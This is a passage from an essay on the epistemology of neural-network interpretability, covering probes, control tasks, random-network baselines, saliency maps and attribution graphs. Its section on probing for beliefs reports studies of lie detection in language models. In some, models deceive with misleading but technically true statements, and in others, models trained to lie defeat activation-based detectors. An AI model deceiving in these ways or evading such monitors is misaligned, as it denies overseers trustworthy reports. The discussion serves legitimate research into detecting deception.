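where p is the probability the probe gives to "yes". With weights 2 and −1, a constant c of 0.5, and activations 1.5 and 1, the total is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and p is about 0.92. If the property has many possible values, as a word's part of speech does, the probe computes one total for each value and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to one.

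Training changes the probe's weights but not the network's. It usually minimizes cross-entropy loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. In base 2, a probe that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.92 has a loss of about 0.12 bits if the answer is yes and about 3.6 bits if it is no. The researcher then tests the probe on examples left out of training.

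The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* explains how a probe's loss relates to information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, someone who knows nothing about a sentence has one bit of uncertainty about its subject's number. If a probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number, which shows that the property can be decoded from them. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a smaller loss. A high loss may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong probe.

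### A network that ignores half of what it holds

Suppose a layer consists of two neurons whose activations, *a* and *b*, are each 0 or 1, and that all four combinations are equally common. The rest of the network outputs *a* and ignores *b*. A linear probe with a positive weight on *b* and zero weight on *a* will identify *b* every time. The layer does contain *b*, but changing *b* would not change the network's output. The layer may carry *b* only because *b* was in the input and no earlier step removed it.

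Now suppose the researcher asks for a different property, that exactly one of a and b is 1. A linear probe answers "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is greater than zero. To be right in all four cases, it would need

c ≤ 0, w₁ + c > 0, w₂ + c > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding the two outer ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so a linear probe is right in at most three cases out of four. A small nonlinear probe can get all four right by computing r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), where r leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

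Whether the layer holds this property depends on what "holds" means. The two activations completely determine the property, so they carry one bit of information about it. A linear probe trained in the usual way extracts none of this information, because the weights with the smallest loss give every case a probability of one half. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a mathematical framework for measuring the information that a given family of probes can use. By that measure, whether the layer contains the property depends on the family of probes used.

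Allowing any probe doesn't solve the problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. It could also learn the task from the original text, so the probe might be computing the feature itself rather than detecting it in the network.

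One reason to prefer linear probes is that they compute weighted sums, and the next layer of a network usually begins with weighted sums too. If a linear probe can decode a property, the next layer could pick it up in one step. But it may not do so. For example, the layer above the two bits could pick up b but doesn't.

When a linear probe fails, researchers can at least check whether a more flexible one succeeds. In one experiment in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored only 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes evidently didn't cause the low score.

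### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe rather than the network. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to choose one of 45 part-of-speech tags for each word. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise a tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

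| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its success is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. A probe that can recognise "cat" can learn that it is a noun without finding anything in the activations that stands for nouns.

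Researchers still use control tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. But selectivity also depends on how the control labels are assigned, as the two-bit layer shows. There are 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 at random to its four states. A linear probe can learn 14 of them perfectly and the other two with 75 per cent accuracy, which makes about 97 per cent on average. The perfect probe for b therefore has a selectivity of only 3 points, although b is one of the two numbers in the layer. If the researcher instead shuffled the labels among thousands of individual examples, the control probe would do no better than guessing, and selectivity would be about 50 points, even though the layer had not changed. The network ignores b, so even the higher figure is not evidence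 that the network uses it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar puzzle with real data. A probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other results had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the activations can't already contain random labels. This doubt seems justified, because the activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random tag.

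A control is more useful when researchers design it around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting a state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will help the model recover an answer. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 of the main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, though other shortcuts might remain.

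Another control replaces the network with something that can't have the feature. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose readings seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without allowing for chance. If 10,000 regions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will give one.

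In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for BERT, another language model from 2018. They replaced all its weights with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and a simple probe could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. Unlike the salmon, an untrained network carries relevant information, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. "Dreadful" and "wonderful" therefore still produce different activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

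Their remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many networks with the same design and random weights. If B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks. If none matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For part of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a third experiment, the researchers probed a small language model for the latitude and longitude of places. They kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token, and randomised the layers above.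 The last layers of the trained model beat this control, so they had added something to what the embeddings already contained.

With only 20 random networks, a layer has about a one in 21 chance of passing by luck. BERT has 12 layers, and if they were independent, there would be a 44 per cent chance that at least one would pass when none should. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. It matters less for part of speech, because the layers that passed are the ones where earlier studies also found the best scores.

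The test can also reject a property that the network uses. If the two-bit layer computes its activations as weighted sums of two input bits, random weights will almost always produce two different mixtures of the bits, and a linear probe can recover a from them perfectly. All 20 random networks then tie with the trained one, so k is 20 and p is 1, even though a determines the network's entire output. Comparing a network with untrained ones shows what training has made easier to decode, but it doesn't show what the network relies on.

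Controls matter most when the probe has general knowledge to draw on. Some researchers have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words, which avoids training a new probe for every property. But if the activations reveal only that a text is about the Eiffel Tower, the describing model can answer "Paris" from its own training. That answer would be correct even if the model under study had never identified the city. Méloux and colleagues similarly warn about explanations written by language models, since countless plausible stories will fit any behaviour. To test a describing model, a researcher would need to ask questions it can't answer from general knowledge, and should also check its answers about activations from an untrained network.

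### What more a representation needs

For Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could at least in principle misrepresent the property. Decoding a property with a probe is therefore not enough to show that the network represents it. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Both bits in the two-bit layer meet the first condition, but only a meets the second, because the network doesn't use the other bit.

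To show that a network uses the information a probe finds in its activations, a researcher has to reduce that information, leave everything else alone, and find that the network then does worse. Nobody knows in what form the later layers decode the information, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers and asks for a change that reduces the information available to every successful probe that might plausibly resemble them. The change also has to be selective. For example, if a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children waves at us", a researcher might try to remove only the information that "man" is singular. If the change also disturbed information about the sentence's structure, the model could wrongly choose "wave" for that reason instead.

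The misrepresentation condition allows for errors. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, but this makes sense only if something in the network can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. A correlation between activations and verbs can be strong or weak, but it can't be mistaken. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes this objection to accounts that define representation by shared information alone.

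Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with Harding about information and use but rejects the condition about misrepresentation. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses it for anything to do with ink. Yetman thinks the misrepresentation condition wrongly ties accurate representation to success and misrepresentation to failure. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who never leaves them. These examples show that people can fail with an accurate map and succeed with an inaccurate one. But they both assume that a map can be right or wrong about the streets, which is all Harding's condition requires.

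If networks can misrepresent, researchers also have to rethink what a probe's accuracy means, because a more accurate probe can be a worse guide to what the network represents. Researchers normally score a probe against correct labels. Suppose a network represents one word in ten as the wrong part of speech and uses those wrong representations to produce its output. A probe that decoded these representations perfectly would score 90 per cent. A probe that scored 99 per cent would be decoding something other than the representations the network uses, perhaps the identity of the words.

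### Probing for beliefs

The difference between what is true and what a network represents as true matters most to researchers who hope to find a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on true and false statements about several topics and tested them on another topic, to check that they had found something general. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other subjects correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts.

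Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true, but the probes got only 37 to 41 per cent of them right, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18 per cent, so these probes did respond to it, but far too little. The researchers trained new probes that also saw the original scientific facts and 550 statements about companies with "not" in them. These scored only 53 to 60 per cent on the negated facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

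Adding more varied statements should help, and later work suggests that it does. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate and coherent (for example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one), the model should use it, and it should work the same way across subjects. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies these standards to whole layers and to single attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, and probes trained on diverse data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Overall, these results are much better than the 2023 result,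 but moderate coherence is still a difficulty for the view that the state is a belief about a particular statement and not just a response to how true it sounds.

A probe that does well on all four standards might still have learned to detect what the researchers accept rather than what is true. Researchers can label a statement as true only if they think it is true, so the two coincide in their data, and adding more labelled statements can't separate them. A probe for one would give different results from a probe for the other only where the researchers are wrong or don't know the answer.

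Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that to train a probe for a proposition, someone has to know when the proposition is true. That is easy in the board game Othello, where researchers trained a network on lists of moves and then probed it for the position of each piece. The moves determine the board, so every label is certain. Labeling is much harder in realistic cases. Chalmers also objects that a probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it, although researchers can add an intervention to test use.

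Chalmers wants to know what a system believes and wants, and detecting the concepts it is using isn't enough to show that. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even a probe for the whole proposition wouldn't show whether the system believes it, wants it, or is only supposing it. Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily to goals, because researchers have no independent information about a system's goals that they could use to label the examples.

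Lie detection has these difficulties and one more. A truth probe can at best show that a model represents its own statement as false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss.

### How the positions judge a probe

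A follower of van Fraassen can accept that a probe will print a number above 0.5 when someone enters a true statement and below 0.5 for a false one. This is a claim about what appears on screens, so she can rely on it without deciding whether the model represents truth. The result with "not" counts against the claim as much for her as for a realist, because the wrong numbers appeared. She can also distinguish a from b, since only one of them affects the output when changed.

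Her caution is better justified here than it was with bacteria. Nobody could name an alternative to the bacterium that would produce the same images and then behave differently on the next slide. With truth probes, an alternative emerged as soon as Levinstein and Herrmann tested negated statements. A realist who had concluded in 2023 that the probe had found the model's representation of truth would have wrongly expected it to work on those statements too.

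Shapere requires a signal from the thing observed, not just a correlation with it. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm but receives no signal from it, because low pressure both affects the barometer and helps to bring the storm. In the same way, a truth probe might respond to how familiar a statement sounds, which often goes along with truth. The researcher would then be observing familiarity and inferring truth from it.

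By this standard, a linear probe observes b about as directly as anything could. The nonlinear probe, by contrast, receives a and b and computes whether exactly one of them is 1. Nothing in the layer corresponds to that answer beforehand. Shapere allows calculation inside a receptor, but calculation can't make the answer a state of the network. His account therefore gives a reason other than accuracy to care about simple probes.

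Alspector-Kelly thinks that observation requires only a reliable process. Anyone who holds this view has to say what the probe is reliable about. Accuracy on labelled data shows that it is reliable about the sentences, or about the Othello board, but does not show that it is reliable about the network's own representation. People can't calibrate the probe against that representation because they have no other access to it. With early thermometers, they could at least compare the readings with what their hands felt.

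A test can also be too narrow to reveal what a probe responds to. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* describes a probe that caught most lies but also flagged the model when it was writing fiction. The probe may have been detecting that the model was doing something other than recalling facts. Training it on more varied examples made it more specific, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of text.

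Researchers can come closest to calibrating a probe by putting a known belief into a model and checking whether the probe finds it, much as Davis's team tested their tank by adding argon. *Did you lie* applies this test to 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie and whose hidden beliefs they had verified. They also tested detectors on 31 models that they had only told to lie, and the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the models trained to lie, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. The researchers concluded that existing detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying.

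The argon that Davis's team added was chemically the same as the argon that neutrinos produced. But nobody knows whether a belief that researchers train into a model takes the same form as one the model acquires in the ordinary way. A probe that found every planted belief could still miss ones the model acquired ordinarily.

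## Whether attribution scores describe the network or the method

A probe can decode information that a network never uses. Attribution methods instead start from the output and score how much each part of the input or network contributed to it. For image classifiers, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map, or saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. A hospital might use one to find out whether a classifier's output for an X-ray depended on a shadow on the lung or a watermark in the corner.

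### Four ways of asking "what if"

"Contributed" is vague, so each method replaces it with a definite question about what the output would be if something were different.

The gradient score for an input xᵢ is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes when a researcher changes xᵢ very slightly and leaves the other inputs alone. The ablation score is how much the output falls when the researcher replaces the input altogether, for example with zero or a grey patch.

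Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method is used partly because a gradient can be zero even when an input matters. If the output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays flat after that, the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 multiplies the change in x by the average gradient over that change, giving 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in the output.

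The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To score a network's inputs, a researcher starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is its average effect over every possible order. Ten inputs can be switched in 3,628,800 orders, so software usually estimates the average. SHAP is the best-known family of such methods.

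These methods can disagree even about a function as simple as f = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1):

| Method | Comparison | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A very small change | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation | Each input set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley values | Baseline (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | Baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

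The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 1 at the point (1, 1). On the line from (0, 0), both inputs equal α, so the gradient for x₁ rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages ½. On the line from (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so the method attributes the whole increase to x₂.

All of these calculations are correct, and their disagreement resembles the one between two heights given for Mauna Kea in Hawaii. The mountain rises about 4,200 metres above sea level and about 10,000 metres above its base on the sea floor. Both figures are right, and a surveyor would mislead people only by reporting one without saying what it was measured from. The disagreement is therefore not an artifact in the microscopist's sense, like the coloured fringes that early lenses put around objects.

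### Whether a relation can be observed

An attribution score is a relation between a network, an input and a comparison that someone has chosen. Anyone who does the calculation with the same input and comparison gets the same answer, so the score isn't subjective. Joshi and colleagues borrow the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" to make the related point that what people can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. But the iron filing in their example was already magnetised before anyone brought the magnet. Similarly, it is a fact about x₁x₂ that its scores are (0, 1) relative to (1, 0). With the integrated gradients for every input from one baseline, someone could even work out the whole function, up to a constant, by adding up the scores for each input.

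People can easily observe some relations, such as one tree being taller than another. An attribution score is harder to observe because one side of the comparison is usually an input that nobody has given the network. This raises Ladyman's problem, but only in a mild form, because a researcher can run the network on (1, 1) and then on (1, 0) and read both outputs from a screen. An ablation score is the difference between two such outputs.

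She can't learn from this which comparison to make. Suppose x₁ = 1 means a room contains oxygen, x₂ = 1 means someone strikes a match, and x₁x₂ = 1 means there is a fire. Most people would blame the match, because rooms normally contain oxygen, and the baseline (1, 0) also attributes the fire to the match. In a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out, they would blame the leak that let it in. The function x₁x₂ doesn't determine which situation is normal.

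Input scores also leave out how the network computes its answer. One network could multiply x₁ and x₂ directly, and another could compute ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4, which always equals x₁x₂. All four methods give both networks the same scores. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a network's internal features from a heat map, though not to a hospital that wants to know about a watermark.

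### Heat maps that don't need the network

Some attribution methods produce artifacts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. A map that describes what the network has learned should change a great deal as that learning is erased.

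When the network's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer to mark the broad regions that matter. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network.

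In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, people could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A score's sign indicates whether the pixel raises or lowers the output. The bird remained visible because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network does, and a bright one can score highly.

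In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled labels. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores across most of the digit. A person could easily have taken this map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

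This comparison with a random network is like the one that Méloux and colleagues later used for probes. A map that stays the same without the training can't be evidence of what the training produced. Passing the test shows much less, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless coloured dots would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. But it suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map may change partly because of the added noise. It also warns that results depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

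### When the scores are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether people can use attribution scores to predict what a network will do if an input changes somewhat. Someone who was refused a loan might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether changing the watermark would alter the diagnosis.

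Two networks can get the same attribution score even though they respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose each network has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first computes f(x) = x. The second computes 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1. But raising the input slightly above 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. A score of zero also doesn't mean that small changes in the input have no effect. A function that falls from 0 to −1 at x = 0.5 and climbs back to 0 at x = 1 gets a score of zero, although it is rising steeply at x = 1.

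The theorem generalises this example to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which of two behaviours a network has near a given input, such as rising or falling. No way of interpreting the scores guarantees that this person will do better than tossing a coin, for which the rates of correctly recognising the two behaviours add up to one.

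The result requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood that the person is asking about. It also requires the possible networks to be varied enough to combine either behaviour near the input with many different behaviours further away. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second condition, but linear models don't. The result concerns the worst case, so networks trained on real data might behave well enough for the scores to be informative.

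Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution scores predict how a network's output changes when an input changes, using five datasets of tables and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and varied single inputs by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The choice of baseline affected the results for integrated gradients, and nobody could have known in advance which baseline would do better. Gradients and other methods that use only the network's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was about as good as guessing.

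The image results are less damaging to heat maps than they seem, because the experiment changed one pixel at a time, while people who look at a heat map usually care about a region such as a watermark. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions whose inputs are correlated, but also shows that methods can avoid it by scoring groups of inputs together. For x₁x₂, giving the pair a single score of 1 would avoid dividing the credit between the two inputs.

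The theorem doesn't show that any score is wrong. Integrated gradients correctly divides up the difference between the output and the baseline output, but people go wrong when they use this to answer a question about small changes. The gradient answers that question, but only for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the values.

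They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing it by running the network many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, more than 90 per cent of the time, whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the input. Repeated runs are slow, but they test the question directly instead of relying on an inference from a score.

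### A defence of approximate explanations

Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, without changing how it works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that they only approximate what the model does, and she prefers models simple enough to understand directly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that scientists learn a great deal from deliberate simplifications. Even a model simple enough to understand directly only approximates the world.

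Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on, and argues that post-hoc methods can help scientists understand the phenomenon even if they explain the model imperfectly. Oh supports this with two ideas. Under "mediated understanding", scientists draw a hypothesis from a heat map, test it on the world, and use what they learn to guide their next use of the method. Under "bounded factivity", an explanation can be true within limits that its users state openly.

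His main example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used attribution methods to find which parts of the images the networks relied on. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network instead relied mainly on two other kinds of cell and on nerve structures. The attribution maps also led the researchers to measure how far the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, were from nearby fat cells. The distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and body mass index.

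This is a good defence of using heat maps to find hypotheses. But the evidence about fat cells came from measuring tissue, and it would be just as strong if the idea had come from a faulty map or a lucky guess. The claim that the best network focused on nerve structures, however, is about the network, so it depends on whether the maps are accurate. Oh's main argument doesn't support such claims. Like Bilodeau and colleagues, he takes their results as a reason to design methods for particular tasks. He also acknowledges that his case rests mainly on one study and that he gives no way to measure whether an explanation stays within its bounds.

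### Scores inside a substitute

Researchers can also apply attribution inside a language model. The graph that Anthropic's researchers drew for the Dallas prompt is an attribution graph, a diagram of how features activated one another while the model chose its next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

A language model of this type uses attention to move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs to process the information at each token's position. The researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace every MLP with the transcoder. For a small 18-layer model, the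 largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token.

The substitute makes mistakes, so the researchers adapt it to one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze the attention patterns and the divisors that rescale activations at their values from that run. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference as an "error node". The adapted substitute then reproduces the original's activations and output on that prompt exactly.

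Freezing these values makes the direct effects between features linear. The score for a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features, and the scores of all the connections into a feature add up to its total input. If one feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, a second has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.3, the total input is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7.

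In a linear system, ablation to zero, integrated gradients from zero and Shapley values from zero all give the same scores, so the disagreement about x₁x₂ disappears. But making a network linear requires the same kind of choice that caused the disagreement. Attention multiplies how strongly the model attends to a position by the information found there, which is a product of the form x₁x₂. Freezing the first factor makes the product linear but gives all the credit to the second, just as the baseline (1, 0) does.

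Ameisen and colleagues show that an attribution graph can omit part of how a model reached its output. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason presumably involves the "Aunt" before it. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

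After computing the scores, the researchers remove most of the weaker nodes, typically keeping a tenth of all nodes and losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The labels they then add by hand can be wrong, even for arithmetic. From examples of text alone, they thought one feature meant that a sum ends in 5. When they tested it on every sum of two numbers below 100, they found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

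A claim such as "the model first worked out the state and then its capital" therefore depends on the transcoder, the freezing, the pruning and the labels, as well as on the recorded activations. The kind of transcoder also affects the graph. When researchers had a model complete an analogy with Copenhagen, using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a graph with a chain of seven Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, the chain collapsed into features at the first layer. Scores from two different baselines can both be right, but these two graphs can't both be right if they are meant to show the steps the original model took. If the original model did go through the chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism, even though it is easier to read.

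### How well the substitute matches

The unadapted substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a set of test prompts. The set was demanding because it excluded prompts on which the original was correct with more than 80 per cent confidence. The adapted substitute always agrees with the original, but only because the error nodes correct its errors. It would still meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a faithful explanation, since it matches the original's activations at every layer on the one prompt it is adapted to.

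Ameisen and colleagues therefore also measure how much each graph depends on error nodes. A graph's completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. Its replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. The replacement score is usually lower because losses accumulate. If 80 per cent of the input at each step comes from features, 64 per cent of the influence has avoided error nodes after two steps and 41 per cent after four. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph of the same prompt built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

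Neither score shows that the original works in the same way, so the researchers also changed features in the original and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. When they removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores ranked the effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also made the same changes in the original and the adapted substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). After several layers, the effects diverged badly, especially in size. Larger transcoders rebuilt the activations more accurately but predicted these sizes less well, so a substitute that better reproduces a model's activations does not necessarily better reproduce its mechanism.

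The researchers admit that their tests of individual graphs were coarse. They usually changed a whole group of features at once and reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning the model should have added 6 to 6 and answered 92.

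Other researchers have since used the method, and Neuronpedia has published replications by people from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. On 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for its best design. That replacement score means more than a third of the influence from prompt to output still passes through error nodes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that its substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the original's next token 98.7 per cent of the time. This result can't be compared directly with the 50 per cent figure, because the models and prompts were different. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator. With all 32 MLPs replaced and no error nodes, the substitute produced images similar to the original's on 512 prompts.

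These last two results concern outputs, and two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a less encouraging figure for an earlier method, which traces circuits through sparse-autoencoder latents. The circuits that its developers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. So the part of a network that people can follow may account for only a small part of what it does.

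*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter approach by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who study whether models plan rhymes in advance. Under their test, the claim that a model plans fails unless the supposed plan both predicts the rhyming word before the model writes it and affects which word the model writes.

### Looking at a map or a graph

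On van Fraassen's view, anyone can observe a heat map, and the software that draws it creates new phenomena. Someone who holds this view can believe that the printed probability will drop from 0.9 to 0.4 when someone blanks out the watermark, without having to believe anything about what the network "looked at". The hospital doesn't need that further belief either, because it mainly needs to know that the diagnosis changes with the watermark.

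She can use attribution graphs just as freely. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a program that predicts from a graph's shape whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct. Its developers say the method "does not observe these circuits directly", but they hope that circuits leave recognisable traces in the graphs. The predictions can be useful whether or not circuits do leave such traces. But, as with an autoencoder, she can accept the substitute model as a theory of the original only with qualifications, because the two visibly diverge several layers after an intervention.

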